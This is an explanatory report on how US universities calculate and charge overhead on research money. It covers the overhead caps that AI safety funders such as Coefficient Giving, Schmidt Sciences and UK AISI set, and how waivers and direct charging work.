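# University overhead and the routing of AI safety philanthropy: capped grants, gifts and nonprofit intermediaries

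## How universities charge overhead on research money

Overhead is what a university charges a research project for resources it shares with the rest of the campus, such as buildings, libraries, payroll and grant management. Large research universities in the United States negotiate a standard overhead rate with the federal government. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California, Berkeley, the rate for on-campus research is now above 60% of the spending it applies to.

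Private donors and foundations pay for much of the academic work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of them will pay only a fraction of a university's full overhead rate, so they and the academics they support have to choose how to route the money. That choice is hard without knowing what the rate is a percentage of, and many professors do not know. Jeremy Berg used to direct one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs*, he says that most faculty members who win federal grants do not understand the overhead system.

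### Direct and indirect costs

A small group working on alignment theory, the mathematical side of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, might consist of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two PhD students. Their salaries, the students' tuition, flights to conferences and any rented computing are direct costs, because the university can tell which project used them. The group also uses a heated building, the payroll office, library journals, and a grants office that checks the contract and sends accounts to the funder. It would cost too much to work out how much of a payroll clerk's time goes to these four people. Shared costs like these are called indirect costs or, at US universities, facilities and administrative (F&A) costs.

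Federal grant rules define a cost as indirect if it serves several purposes at once and the university cannot readily assign it to each "without effort disproportionate to the results achieved". These rules, usually called the Uniform Guidance, are published online in eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024). The line between direct and indirect costs is partly a matter of convention. Universities must treat computing, travel and technical staff as direct costs wherever they can trace them to a project, while postage, office supplies and society memberships normally count as indirect.

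A university could in principle estimate each project's share of every shared cost, and some countries still require a similar calculation. Berg traces the American alternative to about 1960, when officials realised that estimates of shared costs only had to be accurate for the institution as a whole. The university therefore divides its total indirect costs by its total direct costs and charges every project that percentage of the project's direct costs.

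An overhead rate of this kind is an average, so it suits some research groups better than others. A theory group needs desks and whiteboards but pays the same rate as a chemistry laboratory, even though the government's own formula for utility bills assumes that laboratory space uses twice as much energy as ordinary university space. A funder of alignment theory could fairly complain that the group costs the university less than the rate implies. Berg answers a similar complaint, that a researcher's second grant should carry less overhead than the first because the first has already paid for the laboratory. He replies that one could design such a system, but the university's total overhead would stay the same and other grants would have to make up the difference. That seems right about the total, but it does not show that the theory group's share is fair.

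### How a US university arrives at its rate

The university begins with its accounts for one past year and sorts the shared costs into pools. *Indirect Costs/F&A Costs*, a chapter of the University of California's grants manual, lists these pools. The four facilities pools are depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on the debt that paid for them, operation and maintenance, and the library. The administrative pools are general administration (the president's office, finance, personnel), departmental administration, the office that manages outside grants, and student services.

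Next the university divides each pool among its main activities, chiefly teaching and organised research, by rules that depend on the pool. Building costs follow usable floor area, room by room. Library costs follow the people who use the library, and the students' portion goes to teaching. Student services go to teaching entirely. Some spending never gets into the research pool at all, as Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026) explains: fundraising, athletics and alumni events are the obvious examples. (Attain Partners is a consultancy, and two associations of research universities commissioned its report, so its complaints about underpayment need more caution than its account of procedure.)

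The overhead rate is the overhead costs assigned to organised research divided by the eligible direct costs of all that research, including research paid for by private funders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university's research has $200 million in eligible direct costs for the year and is assigned $69 million of facilities costs and $60 million of administrative costs. The facilities part of the rate is 69/200, or 34.5%, and the administrative part is 60/200, or 30%. Together they would make 64.5%.

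However, federal rules cap the administrative part of the rate at 26%, so the university can charge only 60.5% instead of 64.5%. The rate excludes the other four points of administrative cost, which are $8 million in this example. The cap dates from 1991, when Congress was investigating universities over alleged mischarging of overhead on federal grants. It applies only to universities, which is one reason Berg found negotiated rates as high as 96.9% among independent research institutes and free-standing hospitals. A university can't easily avoid the cap by reclassifying administrative costs as direct costs, because the rules prohibit accounting changes made for that purpose.

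Attain Partners list two smaller limits alongside the 26%. The first, within the administrative part, is a 3.6% allowance for the time professors spend on administration. Attain Partners call it a cap, but in the eCFR text it is a flat allowance that requires no documentation. The second lets a university add up to 1.3 percentage points for the extra utility costs of research space.

The university's chief financial officer, or someone designated by an official of at least vice-presidential rank, certifies the proposal. The university then sends it to one federal agency, which negotiates on behalf of all the others. This is either the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Office of Naval Research, normally depending on whether HHS or the Department of Defense has given the university more money over the past three years. For a major university the review can take months, and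 officials may visit to check that rooms listed as research space are used for research. The National Science Foundation and the NIH apply the rate to their grants but do not set it.

An agreement usually fixes rates for the next two to four years. If it expires before the two sides have settled the next one, the university uses a provisional rate. On a federal award, a settled rate holds for the whole period the agency has approved, even if the university later negotiates a higher one, while a provisional rate may change after a project has begun.

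The University of California also applies its federal rate to other sponsors, including private foundations, which took no part in negotiating it. The university treats the rate as a stand-in for the full cost of research, although, according to the university's manual, it recovers less than that. UCLA, one of the university's campuses, tells its staff to put the rate in proposals to every outside sponsor, with approved exceptions for certain nonprofits. Professors have no authority to tell a foundation that a lower rate is acceptable.

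### What the rate applies to

The denominator in the calculation above is called modified total direct costs, and universities use the same definition to calculate overhead on each award. It is the project's direct costs minus items that would distort the charge. Equipment is excluded, for example, because a 60% rate would add $180,000 of overhead to a $300,000 machine, and buying the machine does not create that much administrative work. The table shows how the current federal definition treats the spending an AI safety group is likely to have.

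| Spending | Does the rate apply? |
|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | Yes |
| Travel, supplies and services, including rented computing | Yes |
| A computer that costs less than $10,000 | Yes, as a supply |
| Equipment that costs $10,000 or more per unit | No |
| Tuition, scholarships and fellowships | No |
| Stipends and travel for people attending a workshop or training course | No |
| Rent that the project pays for space | No |
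| A subgrant to another organisation | On the first $50,000 only |

The base also excludes building work and patient care. The equipment threshold is $10,000, or the figure the university uses in its own financial statements if that is lower.

For a theory group, the rules about students matter most. If a PhD student works on the project for wages, the university charges the full overhead rate on the wages but not on the tuition. If the student instead holds a true fellowship, which pays a stipend with no employment attached, the university charges overhead on neither the stipend nor the tuition. Under the University of California's manual, an award that pays a salary counts as salary even if it is called a fellowship.

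The two dollar thresholds are new, and not all universities have adopted them. Until the federal revision of April 2024, the rate applied to the first $25,000 of each subgrant, and an item counted as equipment if it cost at least $5,000. Each university follows the definitions in its own rate agreement, so the new thresholds take effect there only when that agreement changes. Harrop (2025) reports in *New Indirect Cost (Facilities and Administrative - F&A) Rates* that the University of Colorado adopted the higher figures with its latest agreement. UCLA's rate page, updated in May 2026, still lists $25,000 and $5,000. MIT uses the $50,000 subgrant threshold for awards that start from July 2026, except for NIH awards, which stay at $25,000.

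Higher thresholds put more spending into the base on which overhead is charged. At a 60.5% rate, a group that passes $200,000 to a collaborator at another institution pays $15,125 in overhead on that subgrant under the old threshold and $30,250 under the new one, before any overhead the collaborator's institution charges. An $8,000 workstation was exempt as equipment but now counts as a supply and incurs $4,840 in overhead. The larger base should eventually lower the rate a little, since the same costs are divided by a bigger number, but only when the university next negotiates its rate.

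The rules may change again. On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a broad rewrite of the Uniform Guidance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, notes that the proposal would not change how indirect cost rates are negotiated, because Congress had asked for more analysis first. A stopgap spending law of 2 September blocked the rewrite until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). As of early December, the 2024 definition still stands.

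### Current rates

MIT's overhead rate for on-campus research is 62% for the year that began in July 2026, or 61.3% if the money comes from HHS, according to its *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. Both rates are unchanged from the previous year. They are provisional, so MIT may have to adjust awards that start now once it has settled the rates with the Office of Naval Research.

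Berkeley, which houses the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the best-known academic alignment groups, has an overhead rate of 60.5%. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025), a table of every campus's rates since 2001, shows that Berkeley's rate was 50.4% in 2001–02 and reached 60.5% in 2021–22. The agreement that set the current rate ran until June 2024, and the rate now applies provisionally until the campus and HHS agree on a new one. A budget for Berkeley can therefore start from 60.5% but needs some room for a change. Administration can account for at most 26 points of the current rate, so at least 34.5 points must be for facilities.

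Other large public universities have slightly lower rates. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign settled on 58.6% for the 2026 fiscal year. UCLA and Colorado charge 57.5%.

These rates all apply to work on campus. Universities charge far less for projects housed in someone else's building: 26% at UCLA, 25.9% at Illinois and 5.9% at MIT for sponsors other than HHS. The University of California allows the lower rate when the project pays the rent or the work happens in space that a third party owns or leases. If a group splits its time between campus and an outside office, the university usually charges the whole project the rate for the location that accounts for most of the salary spending. Some alignment researchers spend much of their week in offices run by a nonprofit, so it is worth asking the university which rate applies before anyone writes the budget.

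### What share of an award goes to overhead

People often hear "60.5% overhead" and conclude that the university keeps 60.5 cents of every dollar. It does not, because the university adds the charge on top of the direct costs. If a project has direct costs *D*, all of them eligible, the total award is *D* + 0.605*D*, or 1.605*D*, and the university's share of it is

0.605 / 1.605 = 37.7%.

Out of a $1 million award, the research group has about $623,000 to spend and the university takes about $377,000. At MIT, where the overhead rate is 62%, the university takes 38.3% of the award.

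Exclusions lower the university's share further. Suppose a theory group at Berkeley has $400,000 of direct costs, of which $80,000 is tuition. The rate applies to the other $320,000, so the overhead is $193,600, or about 33% of the $593,600 total. An experimental group with the same direct costs spends $80,000 on tuition and $100,000 on its own servers. The rate applies to only $220,000, so the overhead drops to $133,100 and the university's share to 25%. If the second group had rented the same computing from a cloud provider, the rate would have applied to that bill.

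Berg used public grant data to calculate the negotiated overhead rate and overhead's share of total costs for each of the 100 institutions with the most NIH money in fiscal 2024. When an institution's indirect costs are plotted against its direct costs, grant by grant, the grants whose direct costs are all eligible for overhead form a straight upper edge, and the slope of that edge is the negotiated rate. The rates ranged from 43% to 96.9%. Overhead's share of total costs varied much less, from 21.8% to 37%, with a median of 28.9%. Attain Partners put the average for universities at 25% to 30% of a project's budget.

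I would not, though, expect a theory group to sit at that median.

NIH grants pay for a good deal of equipment, patient care and work at other institutions, which are wholly or partly excluded from the base. A theory group spends nearly everything on people, so its overhead share will usually fall between the median and the full 37.7%, depending mostly on tuition.

Even officials can confuse the rate with the share. The NIH notice of February 2025 that tried to cap federal rates at 15% gave the average indirect cost "rate" as 27% to 28%, but Berg points out that this was the share of total costs. Private funders' limits can be misread in the same way. A foundation that allows overhead of 10% of total costs gives the university $10,000 out of a $100,000 award. If it allows 10% of direct costs, the university gets $9,091. Neither limit is directly comparable with a rate of 60.5% of modified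 total direct costs, and a funder and a university that both say "10%" may still need to check that they mean a percentage of the same costs.

### The routes open to private money

Most research grants are sponsored awards, under which the university owes the funder something definite in return, such as a piece of work, reports, and perhaps rights in the results. The university starts from its negotiated overhead rate. If the funder has a cap, meaning a maximum percentage it will pay, an authorized university official must approve a waiver before the project can go ahead on those terms.

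A donor can also make a gift. The donor can name its purpose, such as alignment research in a particular professor's group, but otherwise gives up control of the money, and the university owes no substantial return. The negotiated rate does not apply to gifts, although the university may deduct a gift fee. Whether a payment counts as a gift depends on its terms, not on what the covering letter calls it.

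A funder can also pay a nonprofit organisation instead of the university. Sometimes the nonprofit spends the money itself on what the researcher needs, such as an engineer's salary, computing or a workshop, and the university never receives it. Sometimes the nonprofit passes part of the money to the university as a subgrant. The university will then want its overhead on that part, and the nonprofit may charge a fee of its own.

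## What AI safety funders will pay

A funder's written rule on overhead largely determines how much research an award can fund, so finding that rule is the first step in choosing a route. At the full negotiated rate, the $1 million award considered earlier leaves a Berkeley group about $623,000 to spend. If the funder caps overhead at 10% of direct costs and the university accepts the cap, the group has about $909,000.

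A funder's limit on overhead can be hard to find. Some funders publish a general policy, while others state a limit only in a call for proposals or its attached Q&A. Universities keep helpful lists of foundation limits, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) warns that many foundations have no consistent policy and may decide differently from one grant to the next. The current call, or an email from the funder's programme officer, is better evidence than a list.

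### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical work, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's indirect costs to 10% of total direct costs. It also bars a university that is the main grantee from charging any indirect costs on money it passes to subgrantees or subcontractors. In its FAQ for institutions, Coefficient Giving calls the university limit non-negotiable. It "typically" limits other organisations to 15% of direct costs, and that wording leaves a nonprofit some room to argue for more.

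The second part is recent. The April 2024 version, Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, had the same 10% limit and worked examples but no rule about subgrants. Under that version, a lead university that spent $300,000 itself and passed $100,000 to a partner could count the whole $400,000 as direct costs and charge $40,000, but now it can charge only $30,000. The change matters most to an intermediary that passes on nearly everything it receives. Federal rules are more generous on subgrants, since they let the lead university charge its rate on the first $50,000 of each one.

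The policy does not specify how the partner's overhead counts. A partner university presumably faces the same 10% limit on its share, but the lead university would do well to confirm this before setting the partner's budget.

The name on the award can also cause confusion. Coefficient Giving usually recommends a grant and another entity pays it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or National Philanthropic Trust, where Coefficient Giving has accounts. A university grants officer who looks up the payer may find a different overhead policy or none. The professor can help prevent this by attaching Coefficient Giving's policy to the proposal.

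### Other funders

Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, does not let awardees spend any of an award on indirect costs unless the award agreement expressly permits it, according to its *FAQs*. If the agreement does, indirect costs can make up to 10% of the total award. A programme manager or another office must approve the rate in advance, and the budget must show indirect costs on a separate line.

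Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI does allow overhead. It offers awards of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other. The main page for the call gives the limit only as "at or below 10%". According to the questions and answers in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), a $1 million award may include at most $100,000 of indirect costs, so the limit is a percentage of the total award. Because Schmidt Sciences' default is zero, a professor who budgets for overhead should still check that the award agreement permits it.

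The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation problems involving AI, also limits overhead to 10%, but calculates it on direct costs. The base is again easy to miss, because the guidelines in its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) give only "a maximum of 10%" and the definition comes much further down, in the FAQ.

In 2026 these two funders issued a joint call with Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the 10% limit applies to projects that Schmidt Sciences pays for, and any of the funders may add its own terms to the final award. Applicants therefore had to write a budget before they knew whose rule would apply. Overhead of 10% of direct costs was the safer choice because it fits within both Schmidt Sciences' limit and the Cooperative AI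 Foundation's 2025 limit.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that awards about $5 million a year in AI grants, sets overhead at 10% of "direct research costs". Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) and *Secure AI Grant* both require overhead to directly support the funded work. That condition could be awkward for a university, because its overhead rate is an average over the whole campus.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has allowed more, though the evidence is old. Its *Grants FAQ*, from its first grants competition in 2015–16, set a limit of 15%. Applicants whose university objected could ask about other organisations to administer the grant. The listings site fundsforNGOs also gives 15% for a 2024 call offering grants of $15,000. Neither page gives the base for the percentage. I would confirm the limit with the institute before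 budgeting on it.

The Alignment Project works differently because a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says the project will cover 100% of eligible costs. The host organisation can claim no overhead, claim overhead at 20% of its labour costs, or calculate its actual overhead and submit the figure for review. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists office rent, utilities, administrative support and shared IT among the costs that may qualify, and advises applicants to involve their research office early. Only the host's overhead is eligible, so a collaborating university cannot claim its own.

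This money went well beyond Britain. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grantees, it reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round and £27 million in total funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Those grants may have different overhead rules.

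Three other funders that academics may approach do not publish a current overhead limit. The first is the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The industry body that now manages it gives no overhead rule on its web page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call that was open to academic labs with budgets of up to $500,000, has no overhead rule either. That call required applicants to confirm that they could sign a template grant agreement, which is the next place to look for a rule. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, especially from AI. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, its application page, gives a range of $1,000 to $500,000 per grant and no overhead limit.

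The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its 2026 round was expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and universities could submit several applications if each came from a different lab. Neither the page for that round nor SFF's general FAQ (2026) contains an overhead limit. In an older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, SFF asked charities with 100 or more employees to keep indirect costs to 15% of the total request. Almost any university would be that large, but SFF has since withdrawn the form. SFF only recommends grants, so the organisation that pays may have its own terms.

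The table gives the most overhead a university could take from a $100,000 award under each rule, assuming no subgrants.

| Funder | Date of rule or page | Limit for a university | Overhead in a $100,000 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | July 2026 | 10% of direct costs; none on subgrants | $9,091 |
| Schmidt Sciences | November 2026 | None unless agreed, then 10% of the total | $10,000 |
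| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2025 | 10% of direct costs | $9,091 |
| Foresight Institute | May 2025 | 10% of direct research costs | $9,091 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015–16; repeated in a 2024 listing | 15%, base not given | $13,043 or $15,000 |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | 2025, now closed | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated amount | Depends on the budget |
| AI Safety Fund | December 2024 | No published limit | Ask the funder |
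| Long-Term Future Fund (EA Funds) | Undated | No published limit | Ask the funder |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | March 2026 | No published limit | Ask the funder |

If a funder has no published limit on overhead, the university will probably start from its full negotiated rate. When the size of the award is capped, that can leave less money for the research. A professor should ask the funder to state in writing what rate it will pay before the research office prepares the budget, though the funder may reply that it will pay the full rate.

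### Percentages of different costs

Coefficient Giving illustrates its rule with two example grants. A $110 grant with $10 of indirect costs complies, because the overhead is exactly 10% of the $100 in direct costs. A $100 grant with $10 of indirect costs does not comply, because the overhead is about 11% of the $90 in direct costs. The second grant would meet Schmidt Sciences' limit exactly.

If a funder allows overhead of up to a fraction *c* of direct costs, overhead can make up at most *c*/(1 + *c*) of the total award. For a 10% limit, that is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. Conversely, a limit of *t* on overhead's share of the total award equals *t*/(1 − *t*) of direct costs, so 10% of the total is 11.1% of direct costs and 15% of the total is 17.6%.

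When the research costs are known and the award is flexible, the easiest way to calculate the award under Coefficient Giving's rule is to multiply the total direct costs by 1.10. When the award is fixed, the maximum overhead is the award divided by 11. Any subgrants must be subtracted first. If a university receives $1 million and passes $200,000 of it to a partner, it can keep at most $800,000/11, or $72,727, as overhead. Under the 2024 wording, it could have kept $90,909.

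Comparing overhead rates can be misleading when they apply to different bases, as in two policies from the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research, a funder unconnected to AI. Its *Indirect Costs Policy* (2021) allowed overhead of 10% of the total funds requested, and its *Indirect Costs Policy* (2025) allows 15% of direct costs. The maximum overhead on a $1 million grant, overhead included, rose from $100,000 to $130,435, which is an increase of about 30%, not the 50% suggested by the rates alone.

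A bigger difference is that when a funder caps overhead as a share of total direct costs, its base includes tuition and large equipment, which the university's base excludes. The Berkeley theory group described earlier has $400,000 of direct costs, including $80,000 of tuition. Coefficient Giving would pay up to $40,000 of overhead, which is 12.5% of the university's $320,000 base. If an experimental group has the same total and tuition but also spends $100,000 of that total on servers, the university's base falls to $220,000 and the equivalent rate is 18.2%. Comparing "10%" with "60.5%" therefore exaggerates the gap somewhat, especially for groups that buy a lot of equipment.

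It can also lead to errors. If a grants officer enters 10% in a budget form that uses modified total direct costs, the theory group's overhead comes to $32,000. The budget complies with the funder's rule, but the university gives up $8,000 that the funder was willing to pay.

Some foundations calculate overhead on a base close to the federal one. According to Carnegie Mellon University's list, the Simons Foundation and the Sloan Foundation both pay overhead of up to 20% of direct costs on larger research grants, but Simons excludes equipment, tuition and most of each subcontract. The theory group would therefore get up to $64,000 in overhead from Simons and up to $80,000 from Sloan.

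AISI's flat option covers overhead at 20% of labour costs, so its value depends on how much of a project's budget goes to salaries. If salaries make up 70% of direct costs, the flat option comes to 14% of direct costs. If the project spends most of its money on cloud computing and salaries are only 40%, it comes to 8%, which is less than Coefficient Giving would pay. A university with high overhead might then prefer to calculate its actual costs, even though the review would take longer.

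### Why the limits are so often 10%

Funders publish little about why they set their overhead limits where they do. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs and explains the arithmetic, but its policy gives no reason for the 10% limit or for allowing other organisations more than universities. Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute do not justify their figures in their rules either. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that it regularly rejects proposals whose costs are out of proportion to their expected impact. This could be a reason to limit overhead, but the foundation does not present it as one.

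UK AISI says it offers a flat 20% option because reviewers can process the application much faster when they need no further documents. That explains why the rate is flat, but not why it is 20%. The food and agriculture foundation pointed out in its 2021 policy that its limit sent at least 90% of the money to the research. Most funders probably find a low cap attractive for the same reason.

Imitation seems to explain part of the pattern. The FTX Future Fund, which funded AI safety until the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, told applicants that it would follow Open Philanthropy's policy and limit university overhead to 10% of direct costs. OpenAI later used nearly the same wording for its Superalignment grants, a past programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Applicants can no longer budget on either limit. OpenAI has since put £5.6 million into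 the Alignment Project, a contribution it described as adding to the existing programme without creating a new selection process.

A 10% rate is common outside AI safety too. According to Carnegie Mellon University's list, the Gates Foundation allows US universities at most 10%, more than twenty foundations pay no overhead on at least some of their grants, and the MacArthur Foundation pays overhead at 29% of project costs. If a new funder chose 10%, university research offices would have seen the same request many times before.

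## Getting the university to accept a lower rate

A university can refuse a funder's cap. Its research office will budget a project at the full negotiated rate unless an authorised official approves a lower one. Approval is often routine for a 10% limit from an established foundation, but the office asks for particular kinds of evidence, and some universities expect the professor's department to make up the difference.

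### What the research office looks for

Professors at the University of California (UC) can't agree to a lower rate themselves (UC Office of the President, *Indirect Cost Exceptions*). Instead, they send the funder's policy and a draft budget to the sponsored projects office, which handles outside grants for the campus.

UC's central administration keeps a Verified Sponsor Policy list of funders whose overhead limits it has checked and found to apply to all grantees. If the funder is on the list, the campus can use the lower rate without further approval. Otherwise the campus has to approve an exception (UC's term for a waiver) for that one project.

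UC Irvine's *Policy on Full Cost Recovery and Facilities & Administrative (F&A) Cost Rate* (2009, last revised 2015) gives a nonprofit funder two ways to show that its limit on overhead is genuine. The funder can publish the limit and apply it consistently to all grantees. Or an official with the legal power to act for the funder can state the limit in writing and confirm that it is not set grant by grant. An email from a programme officer might not be enough, since the officer may lack that power and the email may not mention other grantees.

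If the funder has no such policy, Irvine's vice chancellor for research can still waive overhead for work that is important enough to the campus to do at a loss. This may include a short-term seed award that could attract larger ones, a conference hosted by the campus, or a new investigator's documented hardship. An ordinary two-year grant to employ an alignment postdoc does not obviously qualify.

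UC Santa Cruz's *Exceptions to standard indirect cost recovery* describes a similar process and gives more detail on the paperwork. When a nonprofit funder has a public policy on indirect costs, the sponsored projects office typically arranges the waiver without involving the professor again. Otherwise, the office needs a letter or direct email from the funder stating the rate and the base, such as 15% of total direct costs. If the funder offers a range, the campus uses the highest rate.

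Without that evidence, the professor has to ask for a campus waiver, which usually sets overhead at 10% of modified total direct costs. The professor can request one if the award is $30,000 or less and may lead to others, if the funder provides help in kind, or if the work contributes to community relations, student services or campus priorities. "Campus priorities" is a broad category, and a professor whose dean cares about AI could cite it. A waiver can't lower the rate below a documented cap. If the funder's policy allows 10%, Santa Cruz will not consider a request for 5%.

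Coefficient Giving's public limit should pass these tests easily. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are harder cases because they publish no limit. On a $100,000 award whose direct costs are all eligible, a properly worded letter that lowers the rate from 60.5% to 10% gives the group about $28,600 more for direct costs. But the letter has to be true, and a funder that pays one university 10% and another 40% can't truthfully confirm that it treats its grantees alike.

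Universities are much less flexible with companies. The University of California Office of the President cites a ruling by the state auditor that a reduced rate for a for-profit company is a gift of public funds for private benefit. A campus may still consider an exception for a genuine scholarship, fellowship or community service programme if the company has published a call for proposals and asks for nothing specific in return except reports. Stanford's *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers* rules out waivers for companies and allows them for a company's charitable foundation only case by case. Money from an AI developer can therefore carry much more overhead than the same sum from Coefficient Giving.

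### Why a published cap carries more weight

Stanford may accept a funder's limit on overhead if the limit is written down, public and consistently applied, or if it appears in a public call for proposals. It will not normally waive overhead just because a funder wants to limit it on one award. If a donor with neither a qualifying policy nor a public call asks Stanford to charge 10% on a professor's project, as it would for Coefficient Giving, the request would go to a case-by-case review. Officials can then consider the cost to Stanford, the fairness to other faculty whose projects carry full overhead, and any evidence that the funder could pay the full rate, which counts against a rich donor.

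The distinction makes sense as bargaining. A foundation that has told every applicant it pays 10% overhead can't easily pay Stanford 40%, so the university has to choose between the project at 10% and no project. A private donor has made no such commitment, so the university may reasonably hope to get a better offer by refusing. Agreeing to private requests would also lead more donors to make them.

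UC therefore tells its campuses to look for restrictions that the funder initiated and to be wary of any that emerged from discussions with the campus. Stanford reserves the right to charge a funder a higher rate on future projects and renewals if it learns that the funder has paid that rate to another recipient.

A small funder can get much of this leverage with little effort by publishing its rate and base, stating that they apply to every university it supports, and then keeping to them. A university can still refuse a published cap. Under UC's manual, campuses should approve an exception only when the vital interests served by the project outweigh its cost, whether or not the funder has a policy.

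### The University of California's 2012 review

Much of UC's current procedure comes from a review it began in 2011, when the state was cutting its funding. The University of California Office of the President's *Indirect Cost Waiver Policies and Practices Workgroup Recommendations Report* (2012) estimated that waivers cost the university as much as $356 million a year, when it was recovering about $993 million in overhead. The central office had approved about 1,900 "class waivers", each covering all awards from a particular funder or programme, and campuses could use them without considering what each award would cost.

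The working group did not expect to get much of the $356 million back. Some waivers were for projects that campuses wanted enough to subsidise, and others followed from funders' written policies. If the university had refused those terms, its researchers would have had to give up significant sources of money, so the group warned that cutting waivers for its own sake could harm research. Unreimbursed overhead on work for companies, where the case for a subsidy was weakest, came to only about $30 million. I read the $356 million as an estimate of what UC spent to support capped research, and as a poor guide to what tougher negotiation could have earned.

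The university adopted several of the group's six recommendations. It gave campuses authority over most exceptions. UCLA's *Delegation of Authority* (2017) cites a March 2016 delegation to chancellors, and the central office delegated more authority in 2022. The university now uses the Verified Sponsor Policy list, which the group proposed to replace class waivers. According to the University of California Office of the President's *About UC Rates*, the university also responded to the review by creating standard rates for certain classes of sponsored work. Campuses need no exception to use these rates.

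The group also advised campuses to charge shared costs directly to non-federal funders that disallow indirect costs, though it wanted lawyers and accounting specialists to review the idea first. UC San Francisco (UCSF) has since issued detailed guidance on charging such costs directly.

### Charging shared costs directly

Direct charging means giving a normally shared cost its own line in the project budget, so the funder pays it outside the cap. Harvard's *IDC Below Minimum* gives the example of a funder that pays 25% overhead when Harvard's negotiated rate is 68.5%. The funder keeps its 25% limit but agrees to pay for network fees and space as direct costs, which lets Harvard recover some or possibly all of the gap.

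UCSF's *Full Cost Recovery Guidance for Non-Federal Sponsored Projects* allows such charges if the funder's terms do not prohibit them, they benefit the project, and the university's own cost principles treat them as direct costs. Harvard's *Policy for the Application of Indirect Costs to Sponsored Awards* (2013) directs staff to budget this way wherever possible when a foundation caps overhead. The table combines the two universities' rules.

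| Cost | What may go in the budget | What normally stays in overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Administrative support for the project | General clerical, accounting and purchasing staff |
| Space | Rent and utilities for the project | Upkeep of buildings and grounds |
| Computing | Device support, data centre services, research software | Administrative computing, wireless service, port fees |
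| Supplies | Office supplies used for the project | General office and custodial supplies |

The distinction between direct and indirect costs can be slight. UCSF budgets its "data network recharge" as a direct cost but classes wireless service and port fees as normally indirect.

Direct charging also has to be paid for, through either a larger award or a smaller research budget. For example, the Berkeley theory group has $400,000 of direct costs and a 10% cap, which makes a $440,000 award. If the university adds $30,000 of administration and office space to the direct costs, a flexible funder could raise the award to $473,000. If the award is fixed, the $30,000 comes out of the research. The group then has $370,000 to spend on research, and the university receives $70,000 for shared costs, equal to about 19% of the research budget.

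A funder that adopted a 10% cap to keep money in research may well object if a university budgets overhead items as direct costs. The funder's definition of indirect costs applies, whatever the university calls them. UK AISI, for example, counted office rent as overhead for the Alignment Project, so a university that claimed overhead there and also budgeted rent as a direct cost would risk charging for rent twice. It is safest to show such costs openly in the proposal and ask the funder to approve them.

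The other conflict is with federal accounting rules, which require universities to classify costs consistently as direct or indirect, as UCSF's *Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) Guidelines* explains. If a foundation pays part of an administrator's salary directly and that part also stays in the pool of indirect costs used to calculate the negotiated rate, federal agencies help pay for it again. UCSF avoids this by removing directly charged costs from the pools. According to the 2012 review, Yale disclosed its direct-charging policy to the government as part of its rate negotiation.

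The test is stricter on federal grants themselves. UC Riverside's *Direct Costs* lists four conditions for charging administrative salaries: the work is integral to the project, the university can identify the people who do it, the budget includes the cost or the agency approves it in advance, and the university does not also recover the cost as overhead. The salary of a coordinator who runs an alignment group's workshops could meet these conditions, but a share of the department receptionist's salary probably could not.

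The 2012 working group noticed that moving office costs into a grant's budget can raise a university's estimate of lost overhead even though the university collects more money. Universities estimate the loss by applying the negotiated rate to direct costs. If a campus moves $10,000 of eligible office costs into the budget of a grant that pays no overhead, it collects $10,000 more, but at a 60.5% rate its estimated loss rises by $6,050.

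### When the department or the professor pays

MIT accepts capped grants but does not waive the overhead. *Under-recovery of F&A Costs*, updated in November 2025, requires that whatever the funder does not pay be covered from a central allocation and local resources, and the department head must approve the request. For a theory group with the same $400,000 budget, MIT's 62% rate produces $198,400 of overhead. Coefficient Giving would pay $40,000, so the department would need to arrange funding for the other $158,400.

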